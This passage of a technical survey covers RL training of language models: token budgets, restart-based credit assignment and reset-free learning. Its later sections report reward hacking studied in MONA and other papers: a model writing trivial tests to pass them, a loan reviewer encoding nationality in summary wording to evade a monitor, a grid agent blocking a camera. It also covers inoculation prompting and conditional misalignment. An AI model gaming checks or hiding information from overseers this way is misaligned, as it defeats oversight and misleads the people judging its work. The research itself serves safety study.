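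The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) tests this more directly by comparing two training runs of R1-Distill 7B, one with a 16K cap throughout and one with an 8K cap followed by 16K. The staged run caught up within about 500 steps of the switch to 16K. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) similarly reports that accuracy fell at first under an 8K cap but recovered after 1,000 to 2,000 steps. When the cap rose to 16K, accuracy on the 2024 AIME went from 55% to 62% within 500 steps.

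*GLM-4.5* (2025), Z.AI's report on an earlier model in the GLM series, found the opposite. On a smaller experimental model, training with a 64K-token output limit from the beginning worked better than raising the limit to 64K in stages. The shorter stages lowered accuracy, and the final 64K stage didn't restore it. According to the report, supervised training had already taught the model to write 64K-token answers, and the shorter stages made it unlearn how.

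Differences between the starting models may explain the disagreement. The R1-Distill models averaged 13,000 to 17,000 tokens on the AIME, so an 8K cap removed less of their usual reasoning than it would from a model prepared for 64K. Results from Zavidnyi and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained on three problem sets with the same 8K cap, which would have cut off 24%, 79% and 99% of the untrained model's answers. The trained models lost 6.8, 22.3 and 24.2 points at 64K. They didn't train in stages, so their experiments don't show how much a later, longer stage would recover.

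### Telling the model its budget

Putting the budget in the prompt is the remedy closest to Pardo and colleagues' advice, but it has little effect on an ordinary model. When Zavidnyi and colleagues told the untrained Qwen3.5-4B that it had 4K tokens but let it use 64K, its answers averaged 23,400 tokens, down from 27,300, and its accuracy didn't change. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) also found that an instruction can't reliably enforce a limit. Software that ended the reasoning at a set point gave stronger control, though the best point depended on the model and the task. One 7-billion-parameter model did best on average with no reasoning.

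Training with the instruction had more effect. A model trained with a 4K cap and a matching statement in its prompt averaged 2,500 tokens and 38.3% accuracy with the statement, and 5,600 tokens and 52.2% accuracy without it. Both accuracies were far below the untrained model's 76.1%. But each of these models was trained with only one stated limit, so nothing in its training required it to learn what the number meant.

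A better test would vary the budget from one attempt to the next. L1 (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) trains a model to obey an explicit length constraint, so users can control how much compute it uses. When Liu and colleagues added one of L1's length penalties to their own training recipe, it didn't improve the trade-off between accuracy and length, and training took longer because the answers had no hard cutoff.

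A model told its budget only once, at the start, must keep count itself. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the software instead reports after each step how many tokens remain and how many the last step used, and the agent must decide how many to use on the next step before taking it. The agent's state then includes the remaining budget, as Pardo and colleagues recommend for a limit that is part of the task. These updates are easier to give to an agent than to a math solver, because the agent already stops after each action to read new text.

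### A world that doesn't wait

All of these limits apply to an environment that stands still while the model thinks. A model can write 10,000 tokens before moving a piece in a game, and the board will be as it was. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a model in games that keep moving. They measure time in tokens, so that results don't depend on the speed of the hardware. Each time the model has written a fixed number of tokens, Δ, the game advances:

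1. If the model has chosen an action, the game applies it. Otherwise the game moves on without one.
2. The software adds the new state of the game to the model's context, even if the model is in the middle of its reasoning.
3. The model continues, and can change its plan in light of what it now sees.

Running out of time therefore doesn't automatically result in a score of 0. In Frogger, where the player crosses lanes of traffic, thinking in an empty lane may do no harm, while thinking in front of a car ends the game. The effect of using another token depends on the situation, so the model has to learn when more thought is worthwhile. It can also use new observations to track time, since one arrives every Δ tokens.

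The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on Frogger and on Snake. They started with 1,600 tokens between updates and gradually shortened the interval to its final value. This is the reverse of the staged budgets for math, which start tight and loosen.

They compared the result with two other models, one trained in the ordinary frozen version of the games and one that software forced to act within every interval. The table covers a Frogger task that none of the models had practiced, which was to cross the road and return to the starting square. All figures are percentages of games.

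| Training | Won, Δ = 400 | Won, Δ = 200 | Won, Δ = 50 | Lost by waiting, Δ = 50 | Lost by a bad move, Δ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen world | 49.2 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Forced to act in every interval | 97.2 | 27.8 | 24.2 | 0.0 | 75.8 |
| Moving world | 94.6 | 91.8 | 69.3 | 19.0 | 11.7 |

The model trained in a frozen world never lost through a bad move, but at high speed it was always still thinking when a car hit it. The forced model always moved in time but often moved wrongly. The model trained in the moving world sometimes moved too late and sometimes moved wrongly, but at high speed it won far more often than the other two. With 400 tokens per update, it had no advantage over the forced model.

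Further tests on Snake show which parts of the environment mattered. On the practiced tasks with Δ at 50, the average reward was 0.02 after training in a frozen world and 0.55 after training in a moving one. Showing new states during reasoning raised it to 0.60, and gradually increasing the speed raised it to 0.85. With Δ at 200, the largest gain after the switch to a moving world came from showing new states, which raised the reward from 0.56 to 0.94. On the unpracticed Snake task at the highest speed, the two additions together raised it only from 0.52 to 0.60.

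The forced model trained at its final interval from the start, so it may have done worse in Frogger partly because it lacked the gradual schedule. The experiments cover only one small model and two simple games. Schneider and colleagues note that the schedule requires control over how fast the world moves, which a trainer has in a simulator but not with a physical robot.

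## Where an episode starts

A higher token limit helps a policy that would have found the answer with more time, but not one that almost never finds it. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the policy gets each step right half the time, and any wrong step ruins the answer. Starting from the prompt, the policy succeeds once in 1,024 tries. Starting after eight correct steps, it succeeds once in four. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a problem unless at least one sampled attempt earns a reward. With 16 attempts, the chance of that is 1.6% from the prompt and 99% from the later start.

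The later start also makes the earlier steps easier to learn. Once the policy nearly always gets the last two steps right, starting four steps before the end again gives about one success in four. Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* that working backward like this takes time proportional to the number of steps, while the time needed to search from the prompt grows exponentially with the number of steps. Good states to start from are difficult to find, however.

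### Restarts in games and robotics

Kakade and Langford worked out a theory of restarts in 2002. They assumed that the learner could begin episodes from a restart distribution, a spread of states across the task, instead of only from the usual starting point. Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, estimates how much better each action is than the current policy's choice at those states. It then builds a greedy policy that always takes the action with the best estimate, and moves part of the way toward it:

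new policy = (1 − α) × old policy + α × greedy policy

The step α has to be small because the estimates come from states the old policy reaches, and a very different policy would reach other states. Kakade and Langford proved that suitable steps keep improving the average reward until no large gain remains. How close the final policy comes to the best policy depends on how well the restart distribution covers the states the best policy would visit.

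Florensa and colleagues (2017) generated starting states automatically. Their reverse curriculum begins at the goal, such as a key already in its lock, and takes random actions to find nearby states. It keeps the states from which the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, then repeats the process from those. In simulation, this solved manipulation tasks that standard methods of the time could not. Salimans and Chen (2018) took starting states from a single recorded demonstration of Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards. They moved the start backward from the end of the recording, and their agent scored 74,500, higher than any previously published result.

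Ecoffet and colleagues developed Go-Explore, which doesn't need a demonstration. It saves states it has visited, returns to a promising one and explores from there. In 2021 they reported that it beat earlier results on all of Atari's hard-exploration games. Reda and colleagues had varied the starting pose to make simulated walkers more robust, whereas these methods choose the start so that the agent can reach rewards.

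### Measuring progress by restarting

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) point out in *VinePPO* that few environments allow a return to a saved state, and that Gym's design allows resets only to the initial state. A robot can't return to the moment before it dropped a cup, and a live website may sell its last ticket between attempts. Text is an exception, because the model can restore a state by rereading the partial answer, which is much faster than writing it.

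VinePPO uses restarts to measure how much each reasoning step helped. The trainer takes an ordinary attempt, returns to the end of each step and samples K fresh continuations, nine by default. The share that succeed is an estimate of the position's value V, and the advantage of a step is

V(after the step) − V(before the step)

Suppose 3 of 9 continuations of the remainder question succeed before the policy finds the cycle, and 8 of 9 succeed afterwards. Finding the cycle then has an advantage of 0.56, while a later detour that leaves the success rate at 8 of 9 has an advantage of 0. Most current methods, like GRPO, don't distinguish between these steps, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). The policy doesn't train on the extra continuations, so its training episodes still start from the bare prompt.

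Kazemnejad and colleagues compared VinePPO with PPO on math problems, changing only how the trainer estimates advantages. With VinePPO, DeepSeekMath 7B reached PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer training steps and 1.5 times less time. The smaller RhoMath 1.1B did so in nine times fewer steps and three times less time. The reduction in time is smaller because VinePPO samples continuations, which makes each step slower.

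Poor estimates by PPO's value model probably explain much of the gap. When the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same position, the value model identified the best one barely more often than chance for most of training. The language models in these experiments wrote fairly short solutions. Sampling nine continuations from each step of a 100-step attempt would add 900 rollouts, so the method would take a lot of compute for long reasoning unless the trainer measured only some of the steps.

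### Restarting at the model's own mistake

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, restart from only one point per problem and train the policy on the continuations. Their usual procedure gives each problem eight rollouts:

1. The model writes its reasoning as a series of separate steps. The trainer samples attempts from the prompt until one fails.
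2. The trainer chooses a step in the failed attempt and keeps only the text before it.
3. The model writes four continuations from that point. The trainer also collects four ordinary attempts from the prompt.
4. The trainer computes GRPO's advantages separately for each group of four. For the continuations, it updates only the tokens written after the restart.

In Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO), the trainer chooses the step at random. In Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), the same model reads its failed attempt, with a note that the answer is wrong, and gives the number of the first step it can't justify.

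Suppose a failed attempt at the remainder question has four steps. The model lists the remainders 2, 4, 1, notes that they repeat every three powers, wrongly claims that 100 is two more than a multiple of three, and answers 4. SRPO should restart just before the third step, so that the continuations keep the cycle and redo the division. RRPO would choose that point one time in four. It might instead restart before the last step and keep the mistake, or start over from the first step.

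Theorem 1 compares idealized versions of RRPO and SRPO, both based on conservative policy iteration. A state is improvable if some action there has an advantage of at least τ, and p is the share of states the policy visits that are improvable. The idealized RRPO restarts at random states. The idealized SRPO has an oracle that recognizes improvable states without error, and it restarts and changes the policy only at those states.

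| | Random restarts | Restarts at improvable states | Difference when p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples needed | N₀ / (τ²p²) | N₀ / τ² | 100 times fewer |
| Guaranteed improvement per update | τ²p² / (8HR) | τ²p / (16HR) | 5 times more |

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, R is the largest reward for one step, and N₀ is the same for both versions.

The saving in samples comes from a stronger signal. If one state in ten is improvable, most random restarts begin at states where the policy can't improve much, so the average gain the algorithm has to detect is a tenth as large. Since the noise is about the same, detecting that gain takes about 100 times as many samples. The greater improvement comes from a larger step α, which is safe because the policy doesn't change at the other states.

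Samanta and colleagues summarize the second advantage as a factor of 1/p, which would be 10, but the constants 8 and 16 halve it to 5. That figure is approximate, because the two versions' bounds differ by a factor of two even at p = 1, when both restart from the same states.

The theorem covers a single update and compares guarantees, not typical results. Random restarts would do better than their guarantee if many states offered gains just below τ. The sample count includes only full rollouts, so it leaves out the oracle's checks. The analysis treats these checks as taking little compute, but finding one improvable state takes about ten of them when p is 0.1.

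Samanta and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on 400 olympiad problems, with three runs per method. They tested the models on ten benchmarks covering mathematics, science, and strategic and commonsense reasoning. SRPO had the best score on seven benchmarks with Qwen and six with OLMo. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four of the six benchmarks outside mathematics.

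| Model and test | Before RL | GRPO | RRPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, StrategyQA | 71.4 | 69.5 | 69.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 65.8 | 66.1 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Qwen, materials science | 30.0 | 29.4 | 37.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen, physics | 26.6 | 26.9 | 39.8 | 45.5 |
| OLMo, StrategyQA | 55.0 | 62.0 | 68.1 | 66.6 |
| OLMo, CommonsenseQA | 72.2 | 72.3 | 56.9 | 74.8 |
| OLMo, materials science | 44.6 | 51.3 | 37.9 | 55.9 |
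| OLMo, physics | 45.4 | 42.3 | 33.9 | 54.5 |

RRPO did much better than GRPO on three of these tests with Qwen and much worse on the same three with OLMo, so random restarts gave no reliable benefit. Some scores also varied widely between runs. With Qwen, the standard deviation was 11.8 points for SRPO on physics and 16.7 points for GRPO on CommonsenseQA.

On olympiad problems like those in training, Qwen scored 26.0% before SRPO and 25.5% after. It is odd that practice on such problems improved physics scores by 19 points but didn't improve scores on the same kind of problem. Some of the physics gain may come from handling the step-by-step format better, but the experiments don't test this.

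On 383 medium-difficulty programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SRPO with OLMo reached a higher pass rate than GRPO or RRPO and learned two to three times faster. Training and testing used the same problems with different unit tests, so the results measure how fast the model learned those problems, not whether it could solve new ones. Each SRPO training step took about 1.5 times as long as a GRPO step, so if the speedup was measured in steps, SRPO was about 1.3 to 2 times faster in training time.

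The programming runs also show how much SRPO depends on locating the error. Samanta and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to mark the step where each failed attempt went wrong. About half of SRPO's restarts came at or before that step, so the text they kept did not include the error. At least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of those cases, compared with 16.3% when the restart came after the error.

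Even good restarts often taught the model nothing because all four continuations got the same result. In a closer study of one programming run, this happened on 87.5% of problems at the first training step and 65.6% at the last. As the model got better at repairing its work, the continuations' success rate rose from 3.9% to 12.5%, so more groups of four had mixed results and became useful for training.

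### Starting from part of a correct solution

SRPO can't help much with problems on which the model never repairs its own mistakes. For those problems, episodes can start partway through a correct solution. Xi and colleagues cut worked solutions at five or six points and trained Llama2-7B to continue from the cuts. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model averaged 61.5% on eight reasoning tests. Moving the starting point backward in stages raised the average to 62.8%, and mixing all the starting points throughout training raised it to 65.6%.

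The staged version's performance fell sharply whenever the start moved, perhaps because the model had overfitted to nearly finished problems. In the mixed version, removing the starts farthest from the answer did the most harm, and removing the nearest did little harm. Starts near the answer are therefore not enough on their own, at least for this model, which had also been trained to imitate complete solutions before reinforcement learning.

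*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a method that separately adjusts how much of each problem's solution the model sees. The method solved an artificial parity task on which both imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning failed. It helped little when the base model had already memorized much of the task, as recent reasoning models seem to have done with common math datasets.

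In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) took problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening of a human-written solution that let the model succeed at least once. They added this opening to the prompt with an instruction to build on it, and trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without this guidance. Because the model reads the partial solution as part of the question, the method is closer to writing a new prompt than to restarting an earlier attempt, though the effect is similar.

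The table shows results from bare prompts. "Any of 16" means the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct, and the other columns show single-attempt accuracy.

| Training | Hard problems | Hard problems, any of 16 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| RL on bare problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| RL with guidance | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
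| Imitating full solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| RL on bare problems plus 1,000 easy ones | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| RL with guidance plus 1,000 easy ones | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

The hard problems are the ones used in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy on them, so they were easier than 128 failures suggest. Guidance mattered much more when the training set also contained easy problems. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which updates favor problems that already earn rewards and progress stalls on the others. The imitation result shows that human solutions can be useful starting points even when training the model to copy them does harm.

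**The model's own solutions.** Some hard problems have no written solution. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected solutions by sampling from the model until it got each problem right once. Their method, PrefixRL, cuts each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. The policy practices starting from each partial solution and from the bare problem, but never trains on the tokens of the partial solutions.

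The PrefixRL researchers trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had already learned to imitate reasoning examples. On training problems given without partial solutions, PrefixRL's accuracy was more than 45 percentage points above that of the best alternative, imitating the solutions and then using ordinary reinforcement learning. Both methods used the same total compute, including the compute spent finding solutions. On the 2025 AIME, PrefixRL raised accuracy from 38.2% to 61.3%. Partial solutions written by a Qwen model worked about as well as Llama's own.

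Setlur and colleagues also prove that adding partial solutions doesn't change which policy is best if the solutions are correct and some policy of the same kind could produce all of them. Under those conditions, a policy that is best on the bare problems can also finish the partial ones. PrefixRL learns the last steps first, as in the ten-step example, so in their worst case it needs only polynomially many samples, while ordinary training needs exponentially many.

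Large developers use the idea too. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), on the Chinese company Baidu's model, describes attaching the opening of a reasoning trace to hard questions and using an annealing schedule to control how much help the model gets. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the trainer adds hints only when every attempt in a group fails, so the hints disappear as the model improves.

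**Search.** Some methods explore many continuations from each position and train a model on what they find. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by imitating the results of its own search. ASTRO, a 2025 method for language models, uses tree search to build solutions that include mistakes and returns to earlier points. The model first imitates these solutions and then improves through reinforcement learning, so it learns to backtrack while it answers. Samanta and colleagues contrast ASTRO with SRPO, which goes back to earlier points only during training.

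### What carries over to the bare prompt

The model gets no partial solution at test time, so training on partial solutions is useful only if it improves answers to bare problems. POPE and PrefixRL also include bare problems in training, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement on them comes from training on partial solutions. Setlur and colleagues therefore also trained only on problems with partial solutions. Accuracy rose first on partial solutions close to the lengths used in training, then on shorter ones, and eventually on bare problems. When every training episode started near the end of a solution, accuracy on bare problems improved much more slowly, but the improvement was measurable after 800 training steps.

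The ten-step argument doesn't explain this. A neural network uses the same weights to produce tokens from the bare prompt and from other states, so an update from practicing in those states can also change its response to the bare prompt. A policy that stored a separate rule for each state would learn nothing about the bare prompt from that practice.

The model didn't simply copy the partial solution's approach, either. On one problem, more than half of the partial solutions mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first about 90% of the model's continuations used it. Training made that approach less common and strengthened one based on a theorem of Dirichlet, which had appeared in under 2% of continuations. The same shift appeared when the model was given the problem without a partial solution. But this evidence comes from tracking keywords on two problems.

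Qu and colleagues tested a possible explanation by changing one instruction. In the normal version of POPE, the model often restates or revisits parts of the solution it was given. When they told it to continue without repeating or mentioning that text, it solved more of the guided problems but fewer of the problems given without guidance. They conclude that revisiting the early steps brings the model close to states it could reach without help, so it can later begin a solution on its own and finish it using steps it has practiced. The instruction may also have changed the model's reasoning in other ways.

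Setlur and colleagues doubt that joining the two parts is the whole explanation, because answers to the bare prompt changed along with guided answers even when few of the partial solutions contained the relevant keyword. Both mechanisms could be at work. The researchers also trained the model on one problem with a different, solved problem in its context. When both problems needed the same strategy, the trained model had a 63% chance of solving the practiced problem within four attempts, and a 60% chance of solving the other problem when it was presented alone. Ordinary training on the practiced problem reached only 18%. When the problems were unrelated, the solved example gave no such benefit.

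A hint can also make a problem easy without teaching anything useful. If the hint gives away the key formula, the policy may learn to apply the formula but not to find it. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines "hint reliance" as a measure of how much a correct attempt depends on the hint. A correct attempt is better training material if the policy is still likely to produce it from the question alone.

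### Learning without environment resets

All these methods assume that the learner can start again, but a household robot can't unless someone puts the room back in order. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues, 2020) studied learners that act in one endless episode and receive a reward only when they complete a task.

Four of the five tasks that Co-Reyes and colleagues studied take place in small grid worlds. In one, a hunting task, the learner has to pick up an axe and then catch a deer. Without resets, learners in unchanging worlds often got stuck in corners and rarely earned any reward. The researchers kept the algorithm the same and changed the training world in two ways. Environment shaping makes the task easier at first, for instance by adding tame deer that walk toward the learner. Once the learner has caught those, only the wary ones remain. Dynamism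 makes the world change by itself, as when deer wander at random.

They always tested the learners in the original worlds, without either kind of help. Learners trained without resets in dynamic worlds did much better than those trained without resets in static ones, and even did better than those trained in static worlds with resets. Random movement in the world keeps bringing the learner into new situations, so it works somewhat like a restart distribution, but nobody has to reset anything. These tasks suit the effect, however, because deer can wander back to a stuck learner. Objects that don't move by themselves, such as a dropped cup, would not come back this way.

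Later work made the problem a standard test in robotics. Sharma and colleagues built EARL (2021), a set of simulated tasks in which the learner gets very little outside help. Both standard algorithms and existing methods designed to need fewer resets struggled as resets became rarer.

Language agents face the same difficulty when they act in real accounts. An agent can't unsend an email, and if one attempt empties a mailbox, the next faces a different task. GRPO compares attempts within a group, so its results would then partly depend on the order of the attempts. Isolated containers like those Li and colleagues use avoid this, but only for services that a developer can imitate. SRPO would need a saved copy of the outside world at every step, and Samanta and colleagues leave agents to future work.

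## How episode boundaries shape incentives and misbehavior

Where an episode ends helps determine which plans training can teach, including harmful ones, because reinforcement learning strengthens an action based on the rewards that follow it within the same episode. Suppose a coding agent can use 2,000 tokens to write notes for whoever repairs the repository next. If the episode ends when the current tests pass, the notes add no reward. If the episode also covers the next repair, the notes can increase the agent's reward, and training can reinforce writing them. The longer episode can also reinforce weakening a test that will later score the agent's own work.

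### Incentives that cross the boundary

A short horizon doesn't always prevent later consequences from affecting training. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small environments where a learner could improve its future results by changing its own future inputs, then checked whether supposedly short-sighted learners did so.

In one environment, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it can't see.

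| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. With a discount factor of 0, only the current reward counts, so the agent should learn to defect. Krueger and colleagues count defection as a pass because they are testing whether training produces an agent that disregards future rewards when the designer intends it to.

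Agents trained the ordinary way almost always passed the test. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of high-scoring ones and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The inner algorithm still optimized only the present reward, but agents that happened to cooperate scored better when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them. In large populations, agents often learned to cooperate, even though the reward was the same.

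This happened even when the outer loop ran after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step earlier, so its present reward tends to be high. A similar correlation misled Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, even though there was no outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time because its estimate for each action came mostly from steps that followed the same action.

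Context swapping, the proposed remedy, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner gets the benefit of its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and an outer loop that ran every step.

Context swapping failed in a simulated news service, where a recommender could become more accurate by predicting clicks better or by changing what users liked and which users stayed. Population-based training raised accuracy and made both the audience and its interests change faster. Krueger and colleagues built the recommender's influence on users into the simulation, so the result shows only that an outer loop can amplify that influence. The amplification appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.

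Developers of language models also run outer loops when they compare several training runs and continue the best one. They make far fewer selections than population-based training does, so the selection pressure is probably weaker.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, shorten the horizon on purpose. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. A step here is a whole response, ending when the model receives a reward or new input. The two training methods choose the action at step i to maximize different sums:

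- ordinary reinforcement learning: rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …
- MONA: rᵢ + approvalᵢ

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what follows. An overseer can approve of thorough tests because they usually help. If an agent writes weak tests and exploits them in its next response, that response's success does not increase the reward for writing the tests.

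Farquhar and colleagues prove that under this objective an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. In effect, each step becomes its own episode that starts where the previous one stopped. The agent still has an incentive to win the overseer's approval, by manipulation if necessary.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for tests that were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very easy tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. This model earned more measured reward than the MONA model but did worse on high-quality tests kept out of training. The researchers ran each method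 ten times. They had first prompted the model to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected what it explored and learned.

The second setting was a loan review. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewrite. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewrite. In this artificial dataset, nationality always matched the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet its penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, this model's performance dropped sharply. The MONA model's performance didn't change, and it scored about as well as is possible without knowing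 nationality.

The third setting was a small grid in which the agent could end or prolong its own episode. It earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. If the agent blocked the camera with one box, it could then push both boxes in, which increased its total reward if this took fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent trained over a long horizon learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

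### What one-step training gives up

The grid experiment also shows how much MONA depends on good approval. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that already behaved as they wanted, then added noise to simulate a worse overseer. As the noise increased, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without the hack. However, a developer would have to find that horizon without a reliable measure of hacking.

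Approval also must not depend on outcomes. One version of the loan task replaced the usual approval with the score obtained when a frozen model made the decision from the rewritten text. The policy learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the hack returned. VinePPO similarly depends on outcomes, because it estimates the value of each step from sampled continuations. More precise credit assignment can therefore conflict with protection against multi-step hacks.

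MONA's main drawback is that the policy won't learn a good plan if the overseer fails to recognize it as good. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of it. The three experiments provide little evidence of how large this drawback is, because the extra reward available to ordinary training came from hacks. Farquhar and colleagues recommended more monitoring for the systems of early 2025, and proposed MONA for later systems whose plans people may be unable to evaluate.

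MONA does not prevent hacks that fit within one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognizes each test input and returns the expected output. The protection MONA gives depends on the size of a step. Farquhar and colleagues think a step should be the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. If a developer treated a day of an agent's work as one step, MONA would not discourage plans carried out within that day.

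MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning. A model could still carry out a multi-step hack because of a disposition acquired elsewhere in training. An outer loop could also bring the incentive back. For example, if a developer trained several MONA models and kept the one with the highest total reward, that choice would favor any model that had happened to learn the hack.

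### Whether carried text means what it seems to

The rewritten loan application works like the text carried over at a context reset, since the model's next step depends only on that text. After ordinary training, Farquhar and colleagues gave the model two applications that differed only in nationality. Both applicants earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary described a very low debt-to-income ratio for the Welsh applicant, whom the model was supposed to accept, but "very little disposable income" for the English applicant, whom it was supposed to reject, and recommended further checks on the English applicant's job history. Each summary is readable and seems reasonable by itself, so an overseer who saw only one would have little reason to suspect a hidden message.

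The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. When the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign in one experiment, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, the model still conveyed it indirectly. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training. They also found that ordinary training first produced a hack that required little coordination between the summary and the decision, then a better one in which the two steps had adapted to each other.

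InftyThink+, SUPO, CompactionRL and Cursor's Composer create the same incentive when they train through context resets, because they reward a summary for the success of the work that follows, not for what a person would understand from it. The main training method in *Reasoning Cache* passes no credit between rounds, so it gives the model no such reason to hide information in a summary.

Existing measurements only partly address whether trained summaries contain hidden information. The InftyThink+ policy did better with an outside model's summaries before reinforcement learning, but better with its own afterward. The policy may have developed wording that only it can fully interpret, or it may just have learned which facts it needs. Claude Opus 5 gave higher ratings to CompactionRL's summaries, but a summary that reads well can still contain a hidden message. Viteri and colleagues' corruption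 tests show that a model relies on its written reasoning, but not that a person would interpret the text the same way.

A more direct test would be to have another model reword each summary while keeping every stated fact. If the policy then did much worse, the original wording probably carried information beyond those facts. Changing one fact at a time, as in the loan experiment, would show whether the policy acts on what the summary states.

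### Changing the opening text during training

The prompt is the starting state of an episode, so changing it can change what the model learns from the same behavior. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts and leave it out after training. For example, if the training data contain programs that pass the given test cases but fail on other inputs, the new prompts ask for such programs. Wichers and colleagues report that this prevents the model from learning the behavior in general, without greatly disrupting the abilities that training is meant to teach.

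They also found that a request works better if it strongly elicits the behavior before training. A simplified calculation suggests why. Let p be the probability that the model gives the bad answer. In supervised fine-tuning, one example of that answer raises the score behind this probability in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.95 if the ordinary prompt gives p = 0.05, but only 0.1 if the request raises p to 0.9, because the model already usually gives the bad answer and has little left to learn.

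Wichers and colleagues describe the method for supervised fine-tuning, where the examples are fixed in advance. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own attempts, so a prompt that asks for hacks will also produce more of them. Recontextualization avoids this by using two prompts. The policy generates its attempt under a prompt that discourages the misbehavior, and the trainer then updates the model as if the prompt had allowed it:

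- generate: y from π(· | discouraging prompt)
- update: log π(y | permissive prompt)

If the model hacks despite instructions not to, training on that attempt under a prompt that permits hacking reinforces hacking when it is allowed, rather than hacking against instructions. However, the model would have written different attempts under the permissive prompt, so the update is off-policy.

Both methods rely on the model linking the behavior to the training prompt, and that link can persist in deployment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code eight times, with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on every example. Training on such code can make a model misbehave even on questions unrelated to programming. The fine-tuned models still gave misaligned answers under several other system prompts, including a benign one. The results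 with harmless prompts are more worrying than those with the original prompt, which explicitly calls for malice.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation prompt as a learned trigger and proposes a second round of training to remove its effect. The inoculated model first answers questions without the prompt, then trains to give the same answers when the prompt is present. The experiments cover three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and three harmful datasets.

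A related proposal, *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting*, would explicitly tag reinforcement learning episodes meant to teach skills. Earlier training would teach the model that it may behave ruthlessly in those episodes, so that it wouldn't see ruthlessness as part of its general character. This approach could have the same weakness, because a deployed coding agent works with tools and instructions much like those in training, and the resemblance might bring the behavior back even without the tag.

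### Traits that spread across episodes

GRPO reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including habits that did nothing to earn the reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how such habits spread with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s score how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let T be the average of s over the model's answers. Let ω be an answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

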